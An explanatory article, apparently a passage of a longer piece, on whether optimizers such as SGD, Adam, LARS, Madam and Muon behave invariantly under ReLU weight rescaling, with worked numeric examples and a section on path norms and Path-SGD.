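# Does the choice of optimizer change how neural networks generalise? Weight rescaling, balanced and unbalanced starts, and the evidence

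## Networks with the same output and different weights

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function fits a collection of examples, and the optimizer is the rule for adjusting them. Large networks often have many more weights than training examples, so many different settings of the weights fit the examples equally well but can give different outputs on new data. The optimizer may therefore affect which of these settings training reaches, as well as how long training takes. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that it does in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*. They think researchers have paid too little attention to this effect because they based their understanding of training on convex optimisation, where the choice of method mainly affects speed.

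Networks built from ReLU units are convenient for studying the question because one can change their weights drastically without changing the function they compute.

### The network, its errors and the data

A feed-forward network passes its input through layers of units. A hidden unit, meaning one between the input and the output, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. In a ReLU network that function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z): the unit outputs its sum when the sum is positive and zero otherwise. With two hidden layers the whole network is

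f(x) = W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x)),

where each W is a table of weights. A row of W₁ holds the incoming weights of one unit in the first hidden layer, and the matching column of W₂ holds that unit's outgoing weights. Most networks also add a constant, the bias, to each sum.

The loss measures how badly the network fits. For n training examples with inputs xᵢ and correct answers yᵢ it is an average,

L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

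where w stands for all the weights together and ℓ scores a single prediction. In classification ℓ is usually the cross-entropy. The network gives each class j a score sⱼ, and an example whose true class is c costs ln Σⱼ exp(sⱼ − s꜀), which is small when the true class outscores the others by a wide margin.

Training error is the share of training examples that the network classifies wrongly, and test error is the same share on examples kept out of training. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. In an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), networks trained on images with completely random labels reached zero training error, but their test error was no better than chance. With ten equally common classes, that is a gap of 90 percentage points. A small gap does not by itself mean that a network is accurate, since a network that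 labels every digit "seven" is wrong on about 90% of both the training and test sets and has a gap close to zero.

Much of the evidence on rescaling comes from four small-image datasets. *Path-SGD* (Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro, 2015) used all four and gave their sizes as follows.

| Dataset | Contents | Numbers per image | Classes | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
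| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 28 × 28, greyscale | 784 | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| SVHN | House numbers from Google Street View, 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | 73,257 | 26,032 |

Their networks had two hidden layers of 4,000 units each. For MNIST, that means about 19 million weights trained on 60,000 images, so the training data alone are far from determining the weights.

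### Four optimizers

Write wₜ for one weight at step t and gₜ for its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. In practice gₜ comes from a small random batch of examples. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, moves each weight against its gradient:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η gₜ.

The number η is the step size, also called the learning rate. Momentum adds a fraction γ of the previous move, so that steps in a consistent direction build up:

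wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η gₜ + γ (wₜ − wₜ₋₁).

AdaGrad, which Duchi, Hazan and Singer, in *Adaptive Subgradient Methods for Online Learning and Stochastic Optimization*, introduced, gives every weight a step size of its own:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η gₜ / √(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₜ²).

A weight that has seldom had a large gradient has a small denominator, so it takes larger steps. Duchi and his co-authors were thinking of sparse data such as text, where a rare word may be very informative but plain gradient descent is slow to learn from it.

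Adam, from Kingma and Ba (2015), in *Adam*, replaces the growing sum with running averages, which gradually discount old gradients:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η mₜ / (√sₜ + ε).

Here mₜ is a running average of the weight's gradient and sₜ is a running average of its square. By default, each new gradient enters mₜ with coefficient 0.1 and each new square enters sₜ with coefficient 0.001. Both averages start at zero, so Adam divides each by a correction factor that matters mostly in the first steps. The constant ε, by default 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero.

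All four rules have numbers that the experimenter must choose, most importantly η. The tuning protocol is the procedure for choosing them. Usually the experimenter tries several values and compares the errors on a validation set, another portion of the data kept out of training, so that the test set doesn't influence the choice.

### Weight rescaling

The smallest useful example has one hidden unit, one input and no bias:

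f(x) = u · ReLU(vx).

The hidden unit has incoming weight v and outgoing weight u. If (v, u) = (1, 1), the hidden unit outputs 3 for the input 3, and so does the network. If (v, u) = (10, 0.1), the hidden unit outputs 30 for the same input, the outgoing weight multiplies this by 0.1, and the network again outputs 3. For the input −3, the sum inside the ReLU is negative in both cases, so both networks output zero. The two networks also give the same output for every other input.

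The reason is that ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z) for any positive c. Multiply v by c, divide u by c, and the two changes cancel:

(u/c) · ReLU(cvx) = (u/c) · c · ReLU(vx) = u · ReLU(vx).

The argument fails for negative c, since ReLU(−3) is 0, not −3. It still holds with a bias, provided the bias is multiplied by the same factor as the incoming weight. *Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026) covers this case, u · ReLU(vx + w), with incoming weight v and bias w. Every such rescaling leaves the product uv unchanged, here at 1, and the path norm of a larger network is built from products of this kind.

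Weight rescaling multiplies all the incoming weights of any hidden unit in a ReLU network by a positive factor c and divides all its outgoing weights by c. Each unit can have its own factor, so in a network with two hidden layers of 4,000 units each, one can choose 8,000 positive factors freely without changing the function the network computes. A weight that joins two hidden units is multiplied by the factor of the unit it enters and divided by the factor of the unit it leaves.

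Two sets of weights are rescaling-equivalent if some series of rescalings turns one into the other. Rescaling-equivalent weights always compute the same function, but weights that compute the same function are not always rescaling-equivalent. For example, swapping two hidden units in a layer, together with all their weights, can give weights that no rescaling would produce, yet the function stays the same. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, give another example, the single unit ReLU(ax + b). It outputs zero for every input when (a, b) is either (0, 0) or (0, −1), but no rescaling turns one pair into the other.

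The loss depends only on the function the network computes, so it is the same at weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), but its gradient generally differs between them. An optimizer is rescaling-invariant if two networks that start with rescaling-equivalent weights still have rescaling-equivalent weights after every step. SGD is not rescaling-invariant, so two networks that start out computing the same function can end up computing different ones.

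### Two senses of "balanced"

The literature on rescaling uses the word "balanced" in two ways. In one, used by Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro, a network is balanced when the norm of the incoming weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) is about the same at every unit. A balanced initialisation is a set of starting weights with this property, and rescaling some of its hidden units by large factors gives an unbalanced initialisation.

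Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, study the squared norm of a unit's incoming weights minus the squared norm of its outgoing weights, here called the in-out imbalance. It is 1 − 1 = 0 for (v, u) = (1, 1) and 100 − 0.01 = 99.99 for (10, 0.1). The imbalance interests theorists because it stays constant during gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

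Hidden units can have equal incoming norms without having zero in-out imbalance, and vice versa. Suppose a network has two hidden units, each with incoming weight 10 and outgoing weight 0.1. The incoming norms are equal, so the network is balanced in the 2015 sense, but each unit has an in-out imbalance of 99.99. If instead both weights are 1 for one unit and 10 for the other, both imbalances are zero, but the incoming norms differ by a factor of ten.

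Ordinary starting weights can be balanced across units without being balanced between each unit's incoming and outgoing weights. Neyshabur and his co-authors drew each weight from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is one over the square root of the number of weights entering the same unit. Every unit's squared incoming norm is then about 1, as balance across units requires. A unit in the first hidden layer has 4,000 outgoing weights, each with variance 1/4,000, so its squared outgoing norm is also about 1 and its in-out imbalance is near zero. On a ten-class dataset, a unit in the second hidden layer has only ten outgoing weights, each with the same variance, so its squared outgoing norm is about 0.0025 and its imbalance is close to 1.

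The two senses of "balance" are easy to confuse. Zhao and colleagues, for example, describe the 2015 finding that gradient descent does badly on unbalanced networks in terms of disparities between neurons' input and output weights. The difference matters little in that case, because rescaling a few units by large factors upsets both kinds of balance. But a theorem about in-out imbalance does not automatically apply to a network whose incoming norms are equal.

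### Weight decay, dropout and batch normalisation

Three common additions to training interact with rescaling in different ways, and the pair (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) makes the differences visible.

Weight decay either shrinks every weight slightly at each step or adds to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 2 for the weights (1, 1) and 100.01 for (10, 0.1), so the penalty differs even though both pairs compute the same function.

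Dropout switches off random hidden units at each training step. Neyshabur and colleagues kept each unit with probability 0.5. A unit that is off contributes zero however its weights are scaled, so two rescaling-equivalent networks still give the same output when the same units are off in both.

Batch normalisation subtracts the batch mean from each unit's input sum and divides by the batch standard deviation. Any positive factor on the incoming weights cancels in the division, so multiplying those weights alone by ten doesn't change the function. Weight rescaling also divides the outgoing weights by ten, to compensate for a larger input sum in a plain ReLU network. With plain batch normalisation before the ReLU, that division shrinks the output, so (10, 0.1) gives a tenth of the output of (1, 1). Results about rescaling in plain ReLU networks need checking before anyone applies them to networks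 with batch normalisation.

### What it means for one optimizer to be better

Someone who reports that one optimizer beats another may mean any of three things.

An optimizer may reach a given loss or error in fewer steps or less time. Kingma and Ba's experiments mostly concern this kind of speed. Their plots for MNIST digits, film reviews and CIFAR-10 photographs show the training cost falling over successive passes through the data, but they do not measure test error.

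One optimizer may reach a lower test error than another under a given budget, such as a fixed number of steps. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019) compares the optimizers' final validation and test errors after the same number of steps, and separately counts the steps each one needs to reach a target validation error. The error at the end of the budget may be all that matters to someone training a model, but a difference in that error can come from speed alone. Suppose two optimizers would pass through exactly the same functions in the same order, one twice as fast as the other. If test error is still falling when the budget runs out, the faster optimizer will have the lower error, even though the slower one would reach the same function with more steps.

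One optimizer may reach a lower test error than another at the same training error. Only this is a difference in generalisation in the strict sense, because when training errors are equal, any difference in test error is a difference in the generalisation gap. *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and colleagues, 2017) claims that changing the optimizer can improve generalisation even where it does not affect how well the training objective is optimised. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) reports that adaptive methods, such as AdaGrad and Adam, did worse on new data than SGD even when their training loss was the same or lower. Too little training therefore cannot explain the result, but where the adaptive methods' loss was lower, the comparison is not quite matched,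 since a network can also fit its training data too closely.

Networks are hard to match on training loss because cross-entropy never reaches zero. Even when a network classifies every training example correctly, wider margins always reduce the loss further. Two networks with zero training error can therefore have different training losses, and their test errors may still be changing. For the experiments on network size in their 2017 survey, Neyshabur, Tomioka and their co-authors altered the loss slightly so that it is exactly zero once the true class leads by a wide enough margin, then trained until the loss reached zero.

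*A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) includes a small comparison of SGD and Adam that did not match their training errors. SGD finished with a test mean squared error of 0.060 and a generalisation gap of −0.004, and Adam with a test error of 0.220 and a gap of 0.220. Subtracting each gap from its test error gives a training error of about 0.064 for SGD and almost exactly zero for Adam, so Adam had fitted its training data completely and SGD had not. The paper presents the runs as a diagnostic and notes that the settings were not tuned to bring the optimizers to the same point. We can't tell from these results whether Adam tends to find worse solutions or whether SGD would have done just as badly if trained to zero training error.

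## How SGD, AdaGrad and Adam respond when weights are rescaled

SGD, AdaGrad and Adam all compute their steps from the gradient, so their response to weight rescaling depends on how rescaling changes the gradient. In the one-unit network u · ReLU(vx) with a positive input and weights (v, u) = (1, 1), raising the output by 1% takes a change of 0.01 in v. After rescaling to (10, 0.1), the same increase takes a change of 0.1, so the gradient for v is ten times smaller. The gradient for u is ten times larger, because u has shrunk to a tenth of its size.

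When rescaling multiplies a weight by a positive number s, it divides that weight's gradient by s. This follows from the chain rule and holds wherever the loss has a gradient. For a unit's incoming weights, s is c, and for its outgoing weights, s is 1/c.

To keep two rescaling-equivalent networks equivalent, an optimizer has to move their weights in proportion. If the incoming weight v goes from 1 to 1.1 in the first network, it must go from 10 to 11 in the second. When an incoming weight is c times larger, its step must also be c times larger, even though its gradient is c times smaller.

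### How far each step is from the invariant one

Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c divides the gradient for the incoming weights by c, and SGD's step for them shrinks equally. The step should have grown by a factor of c to match the larger weights, so it is too small by a factor of c². The step for the outgoing weights is too large by the same factor.

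If every gradient in AdaGrad's history is c times smaller, the root in its denominator is also c times smaller, and the two changes cancel. AdaGrad therefore takes the same step in both networks, which is c times too small for the incoming weights and c times too large for the outgoing ones. The changes to Adam's two running averages cancel in the same way.

The table gives these factors. The error is the step an optimizer takes divided by the step that would keep the networks equivalent, so a value of 1 means the optimizer keeps them equivalent.

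| Optimizer | Change in incoming step | Incoming error | Change in outgoing step | Outgoing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, with or without momentum | 1/c | 1/c² | c | c² |
| AdaGrad and Adam, ignoring the stabilising constant | 1 | 1/c | 1 | c |
| Newton's method and the natural gradient, in exact form | c | 1 | 1/c | 1 |

In *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, Kim (2026) proves that the factors for SGD, AdaGrad and Adam hold for Transformers, the networks behind language models, where one matrix in certain pairs of weight matrices can be scaled up and the other down in the same way. The AdaGrad and Adam row also covers Lion and signSGD, which use only the signs of gradients or of their averages.

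The factors in the table compare the steps two networks take from equivalent weights with equivalent gradient histories. After one SGD step the networks are usually no longer equivalent, so the table does not show how far apart they will be after a thousand steps.

Adam's denominator also contains a constant, ε, which doesn't change with the gradients. Kim shows that multiplying a weight by s has the same effect on Adam's step as multiplying ε by s. This seldom matters with the default ε of 10⁻⁸. But if the gradients are so small that ε dominates the denominator, Adam's step is nearly proportional to the averaged gradient, and its errors approach those of SGD.

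Newton's method avoids the error by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives. If rescaling multiplies two weights by s and r, it divides their shared entry in the Hessian by sr. It therefore multiplies the matching entry of the inverse by sr and divides the second weight's gradient by r, so the step for the first weight is multiplied by s, as invariance requires. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (Sareen, Pedramfar et al., 2026) gives a rule of the same form for the Hessian under symmetries that also add units to a network.

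The natural gradient replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly changes in the weights alter the network's predictions. This matrix transforms in the same way, but in a ReLU network it has no inverse, because rescaling the weights does not alter the predictions. Many steps therefore satisfy the natural-gradient equations. In the limit of very small steps, they all make the same change to the function, so there is no error. In practice one has to pick a step, for instance the shortest one, or add a constant to the matrix's diagonal to make it invertible. Both remedies depend on the scale of the weights and bring back some error.

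### One step from (1, 1) and from (10, 0.1)

Suppose the input is 1, the target is 2, the loss is ½(uv − 2)² and the step size is 0.1. One network starts at (v, u) = (1, 1) and the other at (v, u) = (10, 0.1), so both start with output 1 and loss 0.5. The gradient is (uv − 2)u for v and (uv − 2)v for u. In the first network, both gradients are −1. In the second, the gradient is −0.1 for v and −10 for u.

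SGD subtracts 0.1 times each gradient from the corresponding weight. On its first step, AdaGrad divides each gradient by its absolute value, so every weight moves by 0.1. Adam's first step is the same because its bias correction cancels the effect of its moving averages.

| Start | Optimizer | New v | New u | New output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | SGD or AdaGrad | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.21 |
| (10, 0.1) | SGD | 10.01 | 1.1 | 11.011 |
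| (10, 0.1) | AdaGrad | 10.1 | 0.2 | 2.02 |
| (10, 0.1) | Newton's method | 11 | 0.11 | 1.21 |

Newton's method also gives an output of 1.21 from (1, 1). The shortest natural-gradient step gives 1.1025 from (1, 1) and 1.1000 from (10, 0.1), so its error here is small.

With c = 10, SGD moves v by 0.01 and u by 1, but invariance to rescaling requires moving v by 1 and u by 0.01. The step in v is therefore c² = 100 times too small, and the step in u is 100 times too large. As a result, the output overshoots the target by about 9 and the loss rises from 0.5 to 40.6.

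AdaGrad does better from the rescaled start than from the original one, since 2.02 is almost on target, but this is luck. Its first step does not depend on the size of the error, so with a target of 1.2 it would still have produced 2.02 from (10, 0.1) and 1.21 from (1, 1), and the rescaled start would have done much worse.

For a general c, the two networks' outputs differ after one step by η(c + 1/c − 2) under AdaGrad or Adam. Kim derives this formula for Adam, with a target of zero. In the example above, the difference under SGD is η(c² + 1/c² − 2). AdaGrad with c = 100 therefore produces the same difference as SGD with c = 10.

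From (10, 0.1), SGD reaches the output 1.21 with a smaller step size of about 0.0021, but it does so almost entirely by changing u, which rises from 0.1 to 0.121 while v moves by only 0.0002. In a larger network whose units have different values of c, no single step size would suit every unit. Kim proves that for AdamW, the common version of Adam with decoupled weight decay, exact agreement needs a separate step size for each weight, s times the original one, with the constant ε and the decay coefficient divided by s. An experimenter can make these corrections only if they know how the network was rescaled.

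### Exploding weights and diverging functions

Neyshabur and colleagues use very small networks to illustrate two separate failures of SGD. In both examples, the step size is 1 and the gradient of the loss with respect to every output is −1, so the step pushes the outputs up.

The first network is a chain with one input, two hidden units, one output and three weights, all equal to 1. Rescaling changes the weights to (100, 0.0001, 100), whose product is still 1. For an input of 1, each weight's gradient is minus the product of the other two weights, which is −0.01 for the outer weights and −10,000 for the middle one. After one step, the outer weights have hardly changed, but the middle weight has grown to about 10,000 and the output is about 100 million. From (1, 1, 1), the same step gives (2, 2, 2) and an output of 8.

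Neyshabur and colleagues note that scaling down all the weights after each update could deal with explosion, but they use a second network to show why that would not be enough. This network has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. The first hidden unit has incoming weights (6, 1) and outgoing weights (1, 1), and the second has incoming weights (2, 1) and outgoing weights (4, 1). In the rescaled copy, both units have incoming weights ten times larger and outgoing weights ten times smaller. For the input (1, 1), both networks output 19 and 10.

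After one SGD step, the original network outputs 179 and 140, and the rescaled copy outputs about 5,877 and 5,868. Shrinking all the copy's weights by the same factor could not make the two functions agree, because the first output is 28% larger than the second in the original network but only 0.2% larger in the copy.

The incoming weights also change differently in the two networks. In the original, the first unit's incoming weights go from (6, 1) to (8, 3), so the unit now responds to a noticeably different mixture of the inputs. In the copy, they go from (60, 10) to (60.2, 10.2), which leaves the mixture almost unchanged. Nearly all of the relative change in the copy is in the outgoing weights.

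A step size of 1 exaggerates the explosion, but smaller steps don't remove the mismatch between incoming and outgoing weights. In a full-size network on MNIST, SGD also trained much worse from an unbalanced start than from a balanced one.

Differences after one step could fade with more training. Kim tested this on a language model with 123.8 million weights, trained with AdamW. After 10,000 steps, Kim copied the model, rescaled pairs of matrices in one copy by factors that grew with depth, reset the optimizer and trained both copies for another 5,000 steps. At the restart, their losses differed by less than 0.0001. At the end, the average perplexity over seven runs was 24.6 for the rescaled copy and 20.8 for the unscaled copy. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The effect of rescaling lasted through the 5,000 steps, but because the number of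 steps was fixed, the gap may come from slower training rather than a worse eventual solution.

Kim imposed that imbalance deliberately. In a 101-million-weight model that started balanced, rebalancing the matrices every 100 steps gave a perplexity of 22.91, compared with 22.88 for ordinary training. Little imbalance developed between that model's matrices during training, so rebalancing had little to correct.

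### What an invariant rule needs

One formula gives the errors of both SGD and AdaGrad. Suppose that multiplying every gradient by a positive number a multiplies an optimizer's step by aᵏ. SGD has k = 1, because its step is proportional to the gradient, while AdaGrad and Adam have k = 0. Kim shows that the incoming error is then c to the power −(1 + k), and the outgoing error is c to the power 1 + k. Normalising the gradient, as AdaGrad and Adam do, removes one of the two factors of c in each of SGD's errors, but removing both requires k = −1.

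Dividing the gradient by its own squared norm gives a rule with k = −1. From (10, 0.1) this rule moves v by 1 and u by 0.01, as required. But the step grows without limit as the gradient approaches zero, which happens near a minimum. Kim proves that an invariant rule cannot keep its steps bounded when the gradients are small if it computes each matrix's step from that matrix's own gradients, apart from weight decay. The only exception is a rule that never moves the weights in response to the gradient.

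An optimizer can avoid this result by using other information. One of Kim's example optimizers multiplies each matrix's gradient by the squared norm of its partner's gradient, which supplies the missing factor of c². Path-SGD corrects each weight's update using the other weights on the paths through it. Other optimizers use the size of the weight itself, or of the group of weights it belongs to.

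### Whole layers and single units

Rescaling a whole layer means using the same factor c for every hidden unit in it. An optimizer can be invariant to this without being invariant to rescaling a single unit. But any optimizer that is invariant to rescaling single units is also invariant to rescaling a layer, because rescaling a layer is the same as rescaling its units one after another. The table shows whether some common updates are invariant to each kind of rescaling.

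| Update | Invariant to rescaling a whole layer | Invariant to rescaling a single unit |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | No | No |
| Decoupled weight decay, taken alone | Yes | Yes |
| Step proportional to the layer's weight norm | Yes, if weight decay does not enter the ratio | No |
| Step proportional to the norm of each unit's incoming weights | Yes, on the same condition | Only for the unit's incoming weights |
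| Multiplicative update | Yes, if nothing caps the weights | Yes, on the same condition |
| Muon | No | No |

Momentum repeats a fraction of the previous update. If that update had the right proportions, the repeated fraction does too, so adding this kind of momentum to an invariant update keeps it invariant. Momentum does not make SGD invariant, because SGD's previous update already had the wrong proportions.

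Decoupled weight decay multiplies every weight by the same number slightly below 1, so shrinking the weights and then rescaling them gives the same result as rescaling first. A decay of 1% takes (1, 1) to (0.99, 0.99) and (10, 0.1) to (9.9, 0.099), and the output is 0.9801 in both cases. Weight decay does not correct the errors of the optimizer it is used with, and it does not restore balance, because it leaves the ratio of v to u unchanged. Adding the penalty's gradient to the loss gradient has the same effect under plain SGD, but under Adam the penalty enters the running averages and no longer shrinks every weight by the same factor.

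#### Steps scaled to the weight norm

In *Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks* (2017), You, Gitman and Ginsburg introduced LARS, an optimizer that sets a separate step size for each layer. They wanted to keep training stable with very large batches, not to study rescaling. In a version of the image classifier AlexNet with batch normalisation, they found that the norm of a layer's weights divided by the norm of its gradient ranged from 5.76 in the first layer to 1,345 in a later one. LARS multiplies each layer's gradient by this ratio and a small constant.

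When a layer's weights grow by a factor of c, their norm grows by c and the gradient's norm shrinks by c, so the ratio of weight norm to gradient norm grows by c². This exactly offsets SGD's error of 1/c². In the next layer, the weights shrink by a factor of c, so the ratio falls by c² and offsets the opposite error.

With weight decay, LARS adds a multiple of the weight norm to the denominator. Scaling the weights up shrinks the gradient norm but increases this added term, so the cancellation is no longer exact. The added term is not always small. In the layer with the ratio of 1,345, the gradient norm was about 0.005 and the added term was about 0.003 (the decay coefficient of 0.0005 times the weight norm of 6.4).

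LARS also fails when only one unit in a layer is rescaled. Suppose a layer has two units, each with an incoming weight norm and a gradient norm of 1, so the layer's ratio of weight norm to gradient norm is 1. If the first unit is rescaled by 10, the weight norms become 10 and 1, the gradient norms become 0.1 and 1, and the layer's ratio becomes 10. The first unit then takes a step of size 1 instead of 10, and the second, which was not rescaled, takes a step of size 10 instead of 1.

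One can instead compute the ratio separately for each unit's incoming weights. The rescaled unit's incoming weights then get the right step, but each of its outgoing weights is grouped with the many other incoming weights of a unit in the next layer, and that group's ratio changes by the wrong factor. With a single hidden layer, one could avoid this by grouping the last layer's weights by the hidden unit they leave. This doesn't work in deeper networks, because a weight between two hidden layers would have to belong to both kinds of group.

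*LARS* has influenced later optimizers for Transformers, especially LAMB, according to *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers for language models. The survey gives a general form that divides any proposed step by its own norm, then multiplies it by the weight norm. If the proposed step comes from Adam, multiplying the layer's weights by c leaves that step unchanged but multiplies the weight norm by c, so the final step also grows by a factor of c. The method is therefore still invariant to rescaling a whole layer, apart from the effects of small stabilising constants and any weight decay inside the proposed step.

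#### Multiplicative updates

*Learning compositional functions via multiplicative weight updates* (Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to individual weights. Its basic rule shrinks a weight's magnitude by a fixed percentage if the weight and its gradient have the same sign, and increases it by that percentage if the signs differ. Rescaling by a positive number changes no signs, so each weight changes by the same percentage in both networks. With a rate of 0.1, the rule takes (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1) and (10, 0.1) to (11, 0.11), and both outputs are 1.21. Since the rule treats each weight separately, it is invariant whichever units one rescales.

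Their practical optimizer, Madam, replaces the sign of the gradient with the gradient divided by its running root mean square. Rescaling also leaves this ratio unchanged. But Madam then caps the absolute value of every weight, by default at three times the scale of the starting weights. A cap of 3 would cut the 11 in the example to 3 and the output to 0.33. Even without the cap, multiplicative updates are limited because they can never change a weight's sign.

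#### Muon

Muon treats a layer's update as a matrix. The singular value decomposition writes that matrix as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain the update's directions and Σ contains its strength along each one. Muon keeps the directions and sets all the strengths to 1, so its step is UVᵀ times the step size. Lau and Su (2026), in *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design*, show that rotating the coordinates of a layer's input or output rotates Muon's step in the same way. They deliberately do not require the same behaviour under every invertible change of coordinates, which would include rescaling.

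Dividing a whole layer's gradient by c changes only the singular values Σ, which Muon discards, so the step stays the same. The errors are therefore 1/c and c, as for Adam. In the two-weight example, each matrix is a single number, and a Muon step from (10, 0.1) gives the output 2.02.

With Muon, rescaling one unit can also change the steps of other units in the same layer. Suppose two units in a layer have the gradients (1, 0) and (1, 1). Muon's step for the second unit points along (0.45, 0.89). Multiplying the first unit's incoming weights by 10 reduces its gradient to (0.1, 0) and turns the second unit's step to (0.67, 0.74), although the second unit's own gradient has not changed.

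Muon's update commutes with rotations of the hidden units but not with rescaling. Rescaling preserves the function of a ReLU network, while rotations generally change it because ReLU acts on each unit separately. The optimizer in *Dead Directions* (2026) has an update that commutes with every positive rescaling of the weight blocks but not with rotations. It separates each block's norm from its direction, and updates the direction using the gradient multiplied by the norm, a product that rescaling leaves unchanged.

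### Invariance and test error

Rescaling invariance guarantees that equivalent starting weights lead to the same function, but not that this function does well on new data, or even on the training data. For example, an optimizer that never changed the weights would be rescaling-invariant.

Rescaling can also make training easier for an optimizer that isn't invariant to it. Sareen and colleagues point out that rescaling can turn a long, narrow valley in the loss into a rounder one, which gradient methods descend more easily. This works when the steepest and flattest directions lie roughly along the axes of individual weights, but rescaling cannot help when they run diagonally.

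Madam is invariant to weight rescaling except for its cap on the weights, so its results show how a nearly invariant optimizer performs in practice. Bernstein and colleagues compared it with the better of SGD and Adam on each task, after tuning the step size. Madam had the higher test error on CIFAR-10 (7.8% against 6.6%), CIFAR-100 (30.2% against 29.1%) and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs (28.9% against 24.1%). Near-invariance therefore did not ensure a lower test error. We cannot tell from this comparison whether invariance helped or hurt, because Madam also fixes the sign of every weight and limits its size, and either restriction could explain the higher errors.

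## The path norm and the optimizers derived from it

Weight rescaling changes the weights of a ReLU network but not the products of weights along paths from input to output. Path-SGD uses those products, instead of the weights, to measure how far a step moves the network.

### Paths and their values

A path runs from one input, through one unit in each hidden layer, to one output, and its value is the product of the weights along it. Rescaling a hidden unit multiplies its incoming weights by c and divides its outgoing weights by c. Each path through the unit includes one incoming and one outgoing weight, so the path's value stays the same.

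The path values, together with the pattern of active units, determine what the network computes. Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2015), in *Data-Dependent Path Normalization in Neural Networks*, write output k as

fₖ(x) = Σ gᵣ(x) · πᵣ(w) · xᵣ,

where the sum runs over every path r that ends at output k. Here πᵣ(w) is the path's value, xᵣ is the number at the input where the path starts, and gᵣ(x) is 1 if every hidden unit on the path is active and 0 otherwise. A bias fits the same formula as the weight on an extra input that is always 1.

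The path vector π(w) lists all the path values, and the path norm is the norm of this list:

φₚ(w) = (Σ |πᵣ(w)|ᵖ)^(1/p), for any p ≥ 1.

In *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015) introduced the path norm as a measure of a network's complexity. They reasoned that large weights into a unit matter little if only small weights lead from that unit to the output. The Path-SGD experiments and the formulas below use p = 2.

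The earlier network, which gave different outputs from its rescaled copy after one step of SGD, has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, so it has eight paths.

| Hidden unit | Input 1 to output 1 | Input 1 to output 2 | Input 2 to output 1 | Input 2 to output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: incoming (6, 1), outgoing (1, 1) | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Second: incoming (2, 1), outgoing (4, 1) | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

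For the input (1, 1) both hidden units are active, so the first output is 6 + 1 + 8 + 4 = 19. The squares of the eight values add up to 159, so the path norm is √159, or about 12.6. The rescaled copy has the same eight values.

Listing paths is hopeless in a large network. The 19 million weights of the large MNIST network form 784 × 4,000 × 4,000 × 10 paths, or about 125 billion. Fortunately, the sum of squares factorises layer by layer. Set A = 1 at every input, and at every later unit v compute

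A(v) = Σ A(u) w(u→v)²,

where the sum runs over the units u that feed into v. Then A(v) is the sum of squared values over all paths from the inputs to v. In the example, A is 6² + 1² = 37 at the first hidden unit and 2² + 1² = 5 at the second. At the outputs it is 37 + 16 × 5 = 117 and 37 + 5 = 42, which again add up to 159. Neyshabur (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, points out that existing software can do this with almost no new code: square every weight, feed in an input of all ones, and add up the outputs.

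### The path norm and the largest unit norm

The path norm is closely related to max-norm regularisation, which limits the norm of the incoming weights at every unit and had worked well for ReLU networks. The largest incoming norm in a network depends on how the weights are scaled. According to a lemma in the Path-SGD paper, if the network has d layers of weights, the smallest value of this norm over all rescalings, raised to the power d, equals the path norm.

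The lemma is easy to prove for a layered network with one output, ignoring units that no nonzero path reaches. We first rescale the hidden units, layer by layer from the input side, so that each has an incoming norm of 1. Then A = 1 at every hidden unit, and the output unit's incoming norm is the path norm φ. We can then rescale whole layers to spread this factor evenly, which gives every unit an incoming norm of φ^(1/d). No rescaling can make the largest incoming norm smaller than this. If every incoming norm is at most M, then A grows by a factor of at most M² per layer, so φ² ≤ M²ᵈ and M ≥ φ^(1/d).

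The Path-SGD paper states the lemma for networks with any number of outputs, but the theorem it cites assumes a single output, and the lemma is false without that assumption. In the example, the smallest possible maximum norm, squared because d = 2, is √117, or about 10.8, while the path norm is about 12.6. With several outputs, this minimum equals the largest of the outputs' separate path norms, not the norm over all paths together. The networks in the 2015 experiments had 10 or 100 outputs. The error does not affect the optimizer, because neither the derivation of Path-SGD nor the proof of its invariance depends on the lemma.

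The original theorem also requires the network to be layered, so that all paths have the same length. It compares the smallest values of the two measures over all weights that compute a given function, whereas the lemma considers only rescalings of one set of weights.

### The smallest weight-decay penalty

Rescaling a network can change its weight-decay penalty, the sum of its squared weights. The penalty is 61 in the example network and about 4,200 in the rescaled copy. For a network with one hidden layer, a simple formula gives the smallest penalty that rescaling can produce.

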